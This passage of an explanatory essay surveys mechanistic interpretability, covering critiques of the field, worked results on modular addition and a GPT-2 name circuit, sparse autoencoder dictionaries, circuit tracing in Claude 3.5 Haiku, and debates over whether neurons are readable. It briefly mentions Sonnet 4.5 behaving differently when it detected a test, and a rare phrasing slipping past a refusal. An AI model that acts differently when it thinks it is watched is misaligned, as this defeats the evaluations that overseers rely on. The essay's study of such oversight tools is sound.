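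The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that human-level AI arrives in two to five years. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be used, and would have done worse work if they had considered only plans that would be useful within ten years. The team accepts that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they think most interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so the next researcher to join the field would do more good by working on a practical problem.

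*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the new approach, argues that practical tests pit interpretability methods against simpler ones that take less effort. The methods that survive are those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The shutdown case shows how this could happen, since the team stopped as soon as reading and changing prompts had worked. Gao worries that a safety method nobody understands may stop working without warning. Google DeepMind replies that reverse-engineering is still one reasonable bet among several, and that it should also have to show results on practical tasks.

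### Doubts about the project itself

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) say they think mechanistic interpretability should receive fewer resources and that people should plan on the assumption that it will fail. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The two object to trying to explain a network from its smallest parts upwards. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Large neural networks are also complex systems, with huge numbers of components that weakly affect one another, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that people should study such systems through larger patterns.

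They add that people can't fully explain their own choices. A driver who picks one parking space over the one beside it often can't say why, because too many small influences contributed. They call it an assumption that a network's reasoning follows specific steps a human could grasp.

Their most substantial argument is that advanced models are too large to summarize fully. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a paragraph that explained the model would have to compress it by a factor of about a billion. If so short a description could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. For example, it might correctly state that a model refuses to help build weapons but omit the one unusual phrasing that gets past the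 refusal.

The argument from size is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but few interpretability researchers are trying to do that. No programmer knows all the code of an operating system. Each one understands some parts in detail and relies on short descriptions of the rest. This works because other programmers divided the system into parts with limited connections. A network might not divide into such parts. If any weight could matter to any behaviour, a partial description would be unsafe to rely on, and the argument from size would be much stronger.

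Some philosophers are more hopeful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. The clock-arithmetic network did contain one, a Fourier method that was there before anybody noticed it, but that network was tiny and had a single task. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook draw a lesson from biology that is nearly the opposite of Hendrycks and Hiscott's. They argue that studying an AI system piece by piece has failed to show how the whole works, and that researchers should adopt the coordinated strategies life scientists use to discover how an organism's parts work together.

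Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In a 2021 study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different set of sentences. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one behaviour in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They found a group of components that seemed to be responsible, but these explained less of the behaviour when the researchers slightly changed the format of the questions. Both cases are good evidence that an explanation can look right on the inputs that suggested it and fail on others.

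Other items on their list are less relevant. Saliency maps, for example, are meant to show which parts of an image most influenced a model's answer. Researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the network with random values, so the maps could not have reflected what the network had learned. That is a serious failure, but it is little evidence about whether people can trace circuits, because saliency maps aren't meant to describe circuits.

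The essay has two versions, which differ on Google DeepMind's position in early 2025. In the newsletter version, Hendrycks and Hiscott write that the company was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. In the website version, they write this only about sparse autoencoders, which matches the team's own account.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks has helped develop. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. The steering vector that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5 is a similar method. Nanda and Hendrycks therefore recommend some of the same work, though Nanda still sees value in tools such as sparse autoencoders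 for finding things nobody thought to look for.

According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, said at an October 2024 talk organised by the Future of Life Institute that he didn't think people would ever interpret what happens inside these networks, for fundamental reasons, although they might get some interesting clues. The quoted remark doesn't include those reasons, so it is evidence of his opinion but offers no argument to test. Bengio hoped that AI could be made to reach its answers through a process that divides into parts people can interpret. Developers would have to build AI differently to do this, and it wouldn't help anyone interpret existing networks.

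### Whether explanation can keep up with complexity

Limited human attention may be one fundamental reason that understanding will stay partial. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft and Cambridge, argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) that explanations of individual predictions must lose more detail as models grow. The paper starts from the finding that explanations stop helping when they contain too much information, which limits their useful size however large the model is. If models grow a hundredfold and explanations stay one page long, each page has to stand for a hundred times as many parameters. Diagrams can fit in more than text, but only up to a point.

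He doesn't think full access to a model removes the difficulty, which he compares to the three-body problem in physics. Physicists know the equations that govern three bodies moving under gravity, but no general formula gives their future positions, so they have to calculate the motion step by step.

The training data is also too big for anyone to know well. Sarkar calculates that one person would need over 40 years to check the labels of the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image models. A thousand people reading eight hours a day would need almost four years to read the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. People who don't know the data may be able to say what a model did without knowing why it learned to do it.

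Sarkar is less worried by this than his argument might suggest. When an employee arrives late and says the bus was cancelled, the manager is satisfied without hearing about the employee's neurons, because both understand what the manager wants to know. Sarkar expects that very large models will also have satisfactory explanations for some decisions and none for others. Many uses of AI, such as suggesting search terms, are also too minor to need explaining, and explanations cost money to produce.

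The limit he describes applies to an explanation that one person reads, but not in the same way to a program that checks millions of features and reports only the suspicious ones, although people would then have to trust the program. A bigger model also doesn't always need a longer explanation. If it still gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, the same three steps explain its answer, even if it has many more parameters for other subjects. The limit matters most for someone who wants to understand the whole model.

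### The worm and the microprocessor

Sceptics often cite the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a map of the connections in its nervous system, which they had traced through electron microscope images of thin slices. The map helped biologists explain particular behaviours, including how the worm backs away from a touch. Four decades later, however, nobody can use it to predict in general what a worm will do. If 302 neurons are still this hard to understand, understanding a model with billions of parameters may seem hopeless.

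But the map had a gap that Olah pointed out in wiring maps generally. It showed which neurons touch but not what effect one has on another. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because neurons also send chemical signals that bypass the mapped connections. An artificial network has no such hidden channels. The worm shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough to understand a nervous system, but researchers who study AI models have much more than a wiring diagram.

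*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) is harder to dismiss, because Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had complete data. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip that ran early Apple and Atari computers. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers already know how it works. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

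Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked which games still started. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, nearly half were needed for all three games, and some of the rest were needed for only one. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong isn't specific to that game; it performs a small operation that the game happens to use. But a neuroscientist with a similar result from a brain might conclude that the part was dedicated to one behavior. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, which was equally misleading. Other methods picked out real signals, such as the chip's clock, but none of them showed how the chip carries out instructions.

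Interpretability researchers also remove components and look for units that respond to a topic, so they could make the same mistakes. But a microprocessor's behaviour depends heavily on its program, and the game is stored outside the chip. Training stores what a network has learned in its weights, so it is more reasonable to look there for a unit that deals with Texas, although a language model's behaviour also depends on its prompt. Researchers can also do more than remove parts. For example, they can replace the Texas feature with one for another state and check whether the answer changes to that state's capital.

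In another respect, a network is harder to understand than the chip. Engineers designed the chip in layers that other engineers can understand, so a readable explanation was certain to exist. Nobody designed a language model's internal workings this way. The chip experiment shows that complete data and plausible methods can still produce the wrong explanation, but it can't show whether a network has a simple explanation.

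### Engineering with partial knowledge

Engineers in other fields have often managed without fully understanding the systems they work with. Sarkar points to the equations for fluid flow, which treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. Astronomers also predicted the positions of planets accurately for centuries with a theory in which the Sun went round the Earth. So a theory can be useful even when it leaves out most of the detail or is wrong about what is actually happening.

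Medicine is perhaps a closer comparison. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They knew it worked because they had seen it work in many people. But millions of patients had taken it before researchers linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children.

Experience of this kind is more reliable when what is being tested behaves the same way outside the test. Air flows over a wing the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, but Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested. Developers who rely on partial knowledge of a model therefore have to check whether it behaves the same way in tests as in use, and the steering experiment on Sonnet was an early attempt to do that.

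## How much of a model has been explained so far

Researchers have come closest to explaining an entire network when it was tiny and performed only one task. In language models, they have explained individual skills and answers, but each time some of the computation remained unexplained.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

The clock-arithmetic network described earlier is the standard example. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 makes 37. The transformer had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised those and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it could answer nearly all of the others too.

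The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. At k = 1, the numbers are arranged around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock face. At k = 14, each number is 14 places further around than the one before.

The network's first table of weights stores each position as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention heads and neurons combine the coordinates of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

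cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This gives the position of a + b on the circle. The network never has to subtract 113, because 113 steps make a whole number of turns and lead back to the same place. It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, however, some wrong answers score almost as high. For 100 + 50 at k = 14, the right answer, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 places end one place short of a full turn. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores from five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 35, for example, 45 scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets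 about 1.4.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons in the network with formulas. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency captured over 85% of the variation in activations. Replacing all 433 raised the loss by only 3% and had no effect on accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well, but most of what the explanation omits seems to have been slightly hurting the network's performance.

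Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers measure how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. They found that the rotation method began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, but the network's answers to unseen sums only started to improve sharply after about 9,400.

This explanation is about as complete as any we have of a trained network. It took a great deal of manual work, and it may not apply to another network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers got different circuits for the same task when they changed the training settings.

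Multiplication on the same kind of clock remained poorly understood for longer. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on it seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from the analysis, which used a Fourier transform suited to addition rather than multiplication. With the right transform, only a few frequencies matter, and the network multiplies by adding exponents, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² (9 minus 7) and 6 is 3³ (27 minus 21). Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5 on that clock, the same result as 2 × 6 = 12 minus 7. A computation that looks unreadable may therefore only need a better tool, but researchers took years to find this one, even though the network was tiny and they knew exactly what its task was.

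### One skill of GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain only one skill of a real language model, GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In sentences of this kind, it assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

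They traced this to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Gao compares this circuit with his own team's. Some of the heads detect that John has already appeared. Others pass that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third group away from John, so that group copies Mary into the answer.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences that contained three different names. These averages preserve the grammar but not the information about which name occurs twice. A language model scores each possible next word, then converts the scores into probabilities. In the full model, the right name scored 3.56 points higher than the wrong one on average. With only the circuit intact, the difference was 87% as large.

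The researchers also used their knowledge of the circuit to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the name that appears twice, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When they added a sentence about Mary having a good day, the model ranked John above Mary in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

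The researchers expected the model to fail when they disabled the main heads that copy the name, but its lead fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally did something else, had taken over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. To check whether they had missed anything else, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the damage, which should be equal if the circuit is complete. The damage was similar when they removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the combinations where it differed most, they found differences of up to 3.09 points, almost as much as the model's entire lead.

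The layers of ordinary neurons, which the circuit leaves out, also kept running throughout. Disabling all of those layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore reflects the performance of 26 heads together with a large part of the model that nobody had explained.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) later found, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, that even this number depends on how it is measured. They repeated the test with small changes, such as using activations from another sentence instead of averages, or cutting connections instead of whole heads. Some versions gave scores above 100%, which means that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Results also varied widely from sentence to sentence, so an average of 87% could come from scores of 170% on one sentence and 4% on another, with the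 circuit describing the model poorly on both.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) sets three strict tests for a circuit. The circuit should perform better than the full model about as often as it performs worse. When the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to the full model's. The circuit should also contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that engineers had written into a model by hand passed all three tests. The GPT-2 circuit for names failed all three. Of three other circuits that researchers had found in trained models, one passed two tests, another passed one and the third passed none.

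Shi and colleagues stress that these circuits are still far better than random pieces of a model. The heads that Wang and colleagues found do what they described, as the trick with Mary's name shows. But this was one sentence pattern in a small model, and several groups have studied it for years without producing a complete account.

### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Explaining skills one at a time would take far too long in a commercial model, so Anthropic's researchers instead tried to list what a whole layer represents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the features the autoencoders learned were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

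| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Features in use (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Amodei's figure of over 30 million features comes from the largest dictionary. Only about 12 million of those features were in use, so they would cover at most 1.2% of a billion concepts, not 3%.

All three dictionaries used fewer than 300 active features per token and captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The reconstructions therefore missed up to 35% of the variance, and they covered only one layer. To check individual features, the researchers asked a second model, Claude 3 Opus, whether the text that activated a feature fitted its description. They also changed features by hand, and when they raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet began to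 describe itself as the bridge. Such tests can confirm that a feature is real but can't measure how many others are missing.

Templeton and colleagues picked subjects Sonnet clearly knew about and looked for the matching features. Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. The researchers gave it a prompt about each borough, had it describe the five most active features, and asked a person to judge whether any description singled out that borough. By this test, the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A feature with a vague description would count as missing even if the dictionary contained it. Sonnet may also represent a borough with several broader features, just as "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

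Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. A concept had about an even chance of getting its own feature if it appeared about once in every N tokens of the training text, where N is the number of features in use. With 12 million features in use, this means about once in 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues would expect to need about a billion features in use, some 80 times as many. They assume that the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features, and the computation needed grows with the features multiplied by the data. If the share of dead features stayed the same, training the larger dictionary would therefore take nearly 7,000 times as much computation. This is a rough calculation, and better training methods could reduce the total, but it suggests that the computation needed to find concepts this way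 rises very quickly as they get rarer.

It isn't clear what a complete list of features would contain. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. If features keep splitting as dictionaries grow, there may be no fixed total to measure progress against.

OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao tried a more practical measure in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, replaced the model's activations with the ones rebuilt from the dictionary, and measured how much worse it became at predicting text. It did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. This is a better test than variance, which counts all variation in the activations equally, whether or not the model uses it. A model trained with a tenth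 of the computing power would still be quite capable, so the dictionary had clearly captured a lot. But the loss is large for a change at a single point in the network, and the missing part could include the abilities that set GPT-4 apart from weaker models.

Both results measure how much the features capture, not whether people can say what each one means. Researchers have studied that second question in audits of single neurons in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B.

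### Tracing one answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing the steps in between. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

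The researchers first trained a *cross-layer transcoder*. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so it imitates the layer's computation with readable features. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer but can add to the output of that layer and every later one. This keeps the circuits short, because a concept that matters in many layers doesn't need a new feature in each. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

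They could then swap the model's neurons for these features to get a *replacement model*. On its own, the best replacement for a smaller model with 18 layers chose the same next token as the original only about half the time in tests. The researchers had left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or that were very easy to predict, so the rate on ordinary text could be different.

For a single prompt, the researchers corrected the copy by adding error terms, which supply whatever the features failed to rebuild, and by copying the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match doesn't show that the features explain anything.

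If the attention patterns and a few other quantities are held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. If a Texas feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The researchers calculated all the contributions and drew them as a graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they removed the least important nodes and connections. This typically left a tenth of the nodes, and the graph explained 20% less of the behaviour. The remaining graph often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A researcher then had to read through it, label the features and group similar ones by hand.

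For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed the route through Texas that Amodei describes. It also showed a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a more direct association.

Because the graph comes from a copy, the researchers tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then asked the same question about Oakland, noted which features stood for California, and put those into the Dallas prompt in place of the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". This result is hard to explain unless the model uses a step for the state.

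The method still leaves a good deal unexplained. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and the graph doesn't show what causes them. It shows what information moved between words but not why the attention heads moved it, which for many prompts is what a researcher would most want to know. A failure to find something is also hard to interpret. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, the researchers found that Haiku had chosen the rhyme word before starting the line. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

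The transcoder may also simplify too much. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a write-up of a one-week project, used a small model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder represented a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps with the same result. Training rewards the transcoder for using few features, and skipping a middle step can reduce the number it needs. This casts little doubt on the Texas step, because the error hides steps rather than inventing them, and the swap to California is independent evidence for that step. But the error could account for part of the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

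### How long 1,000 prompts would take

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

If "a few" hours means three, one person would need 3,000 hours for 1,000 prompts. At 40 hours a week, that is 75 weeks, or almost a year and a half without holidays. About 250 of the prompts would get a satisfying explanation, or one for every 12 hours of work. The work would take 50 weeks at two hours per prompt and 125 weeks at five.

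The estimate could be too high, because a researcher might give up early on an unpromising graph. It could also be too low for the prompts people actually send. The researchers chose the prompts that gave the success rate of a quarter, and many real prompts include long documents. A "satisfying" result is also incomplete, since Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

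Someone investigating a particular fault could learn a lot by explaining a model's responses to a few dozen well-chosen prompts. But surveying everything a model does would be far too much work by hand, so researchers are trying to automate it.

### Coverage figures from 2026

More recent work gives an idea of how quickly a circuit must grow to explain the last part of a behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) returns to the task with Mary and John and measures how many connections a circuit needs to reach a given level of faithfulness. It compares an ordinary model with one that had undergone adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to mislead a model in order to make it harder to fool.

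| Faithfulness | Connections, ordinary model | Connections, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In the ordinary model, raising faithfulness from 85% to 95% takes 16 times as many connections. A score of 87%, like the one Wang and colleagues reported, can therefore make a circuit look closer to complete than it is. The missing part may be spread thinly over much of the network, which would fit the long tail of special cases that Nanda expects. The adversarially trained model is more encouraging because it needed only twice as many connections for the same improvement. How hard a model is to explain may depend partly on how its developers train it. However, these numbers cover only one task and one measure of faithfulness, and Miller and colleagues showed how much the choice of measure can matter.

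There is no obvious way to combine these results into a single percentage for a whole model, because variance captured, boroughs found, prompts explained and faithfulness on one task measure different things. A model could do well on one and badly on another. Barez and colleagues list evaluation, incompleteness and extending current methods to larger models as open problems. They think the interpretability gap could widen as models grow, because new kinds of reasoning may appear that researchers can't yet trace. They also warn that partial explanations can create false confidence, and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

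## Whether neurons and features have readable meanings

Finding features for the rarest concepts in a commercial model could take thousands of times more computation than Anthropic spent on its largest dictionary. Researchers could skip that work if the model's own neurons had readable meanings. For several years, much of the field believed they didn't. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons mostly do have readable meanings, and that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence. If he is right, much of the work that forecasters expect may be unnecessary.

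### Why neurons seemed unreadable

Cammarata had helped produce that evidence. In 2020 he, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. They also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread from a car detector into a set of dog neurons. They inferred that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons to save space, and that later neurons could recover it.

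This reading grew into the superposition hypothesis, which is discouraging because it implies that a neuron's combination of meanings is arbitrary. A neuron that responds to cats could just as easily respond to teapots as to cars, so knowing that it responds to cats doesn't help predict what else it responds to.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the neurons of their small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

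OpenAI tried to automate the labelling in 2023, in a project that Cammarata started. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* reports the results for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only this description to guess how strongly the neuron would fire at each token in new passages. The neuron's score was the correlation between these guesses and its real activations. A score of 1 meant the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 meant the description did not help predict the activations.

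The test passages were a mixture of random ones and ones that strongly activated the neuron. On this mixture, the descriptions of 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7, meaning that each accounted for about half of the variation in its neuron's activations. On random passages alone, only about 0.2% scored that high. GPT-4 had based its descriptions on each neuron's strongest activations, which were a poor guide to the weak ones that dominate random text.

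A neuron could also get a low score because GPT-4 described it badly or guessed badly. The 1.7% is therefore the share of neurons that GPT-4 could explain in 2023, and the share with a readable meaning could have been much higher.

### The trouble with autoencoder features

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would replace these neurons with features that each had one meaning. If those features belong to the model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 on a layer of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their autoencoders had 131,072 features each and differed only in their random starting values, yet only about 30% of the features appeared in both. The rest may still describe something real, because there can be more than one valid way to divide the same activations into features, but one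 autoencoder's features can't be treated as a definitive list of what the model represents.

The size of the dictionary also affects what the features mean, as when one San Francisco feature split into eleven. This splitting is fairly harmless if each new feature is a narrower version of the old one. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a related fault they called *feature absorption*, which can make a feature's label wrong.

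Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions, and both are present at strength 1 when *short* appears. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each direction would activate both, for a total penalty of 2. It can instead learn one feature for *short* whose direction combines the two. That feature reconstructs the activations exactly at a strength of √2, about 1.4, so the penalty is lower and training pushes the autoencoder toward this solution. The "starts with S" feature then fires for *snake* and *sugar* but not for *short*. Its label fits every passage that activates it, so a researcher who reads only those passages will miss the exception. A feature labelled "deception" could have a similar gap, which researchers would find only by searching passages where the feature is off.

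Another experiment tested whether the usual scores show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Researchers replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models of various sizes with random numbers, then trained autoencoders on the models' activations. In many settings, the features scored about as well on readable descriptions as features from the trained models, and the autoencoders rebuilt the activations about as well. One possible reason is that text is already made of sparse, recognisable pieces, which a random network largely preserves. For example, a feature that fires on the word "the" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing.

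Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. The Golden Gate Bridge feature changed what Claude said about itself, which a meaningless pattern would be unlikely to do. But a high average score across a dictionary can't show how many of its features come from learned computation.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin writes that autoencoders consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity, even when they reconstruct activations well. He says this is because a network uses the same activations to store both its features and the ways they combine, while an autoencoder models only the features. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, researchers stopped hoping to find a single correct technique and started over.

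### Cammarata's second look at the evidence

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, published his essay on 15 October 2026 and calls it a working hypothesis. He had gone back to the pictures that activate the cat-and-car neuron to ask what single thing they might have in common, and decided it was a V shape, which appears in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner, and that round shapes inhibit it. Noticing the V shape took him about five seconds, after he had studied the model for thousands of hours.

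The pool table is good evidence because nobody would expect it from the label "cats and cars". But people are good at finding similarities after the fact, and "V shape" is a broad label. According to HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. If a plain letter V activates the neuron much less than a cat does, "V shape" alone poorly predicts what the neuron will do, and the label has to mention cats again.

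Cammarata also rejects the old interpretation of the car detector that spread into dog neurons. If the network had stored the car in those dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it from their combination, and he finds that none does. The car circuit was the only one of its kind that he and Olah published. He says he never saw another, and to his knowledge nobody else has published one.

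His most direct evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been interpretable. He kept the size and the training data the same but added design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He now rates 99–100% of the neurons in that layer as easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If the superposition hypothesis is right, neurons in a network that has too few of them should start responding to unrelated things. Instead, the neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a large network had separate neurons for specific cars. This counts against superposition in that model, although it rests on his own judgement of which neurons are readable.

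For language models he proposes *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron adds new patterns during training that are related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step followed from the one before, though the combination might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

Other combinations may look arbitrary only because the observer has missed what they have in common. Cammarata, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything*, describes a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

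The "pr" neuron has one function. The "iy" neuron is harder to label. Its history explains why its meanings belong together, but knowing that history wouldn't let anyone guess the third meaning from the first, so the label needs several entries. Cammarata accepts this and would treat such a neuron as having a few grouped meanings. For most purposes that is good enough, provided the list is short and someone has checked that it is complete.

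He also thinks that each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as each answer in a crossword limits the words that cross it, and that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Explaining a whole network may therefore be easier than explaining only the parts that matter for safety. He suggests this might be most of what interpretability needs, possibly in the near term, though he calls the idea highly speculative. Olah made a similar argument about InceptionV1, but that network stayed the same for years while people worked on it.

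### What 1.7%, 70% and 90% measure

Cammarata's best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron *poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%. The simple neuron described earlier never outputs a negative number, but neurons in many recent models can, and their positive and negative outputs can mean different things.

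Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If a neuron's positive outputs represent Colorado and its negative outputs represent cake recipes, each pole has one meaning, but most earlier researchers would have called the neuron polysemantic. If 90% of poles have one meaning, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one meaning at each pole.

He also returned to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now thinks about 70% of its neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 66% and 74% (the 95% range). A larger sample would narrow that range, but the estimate depends more on what counts as one main meaning.

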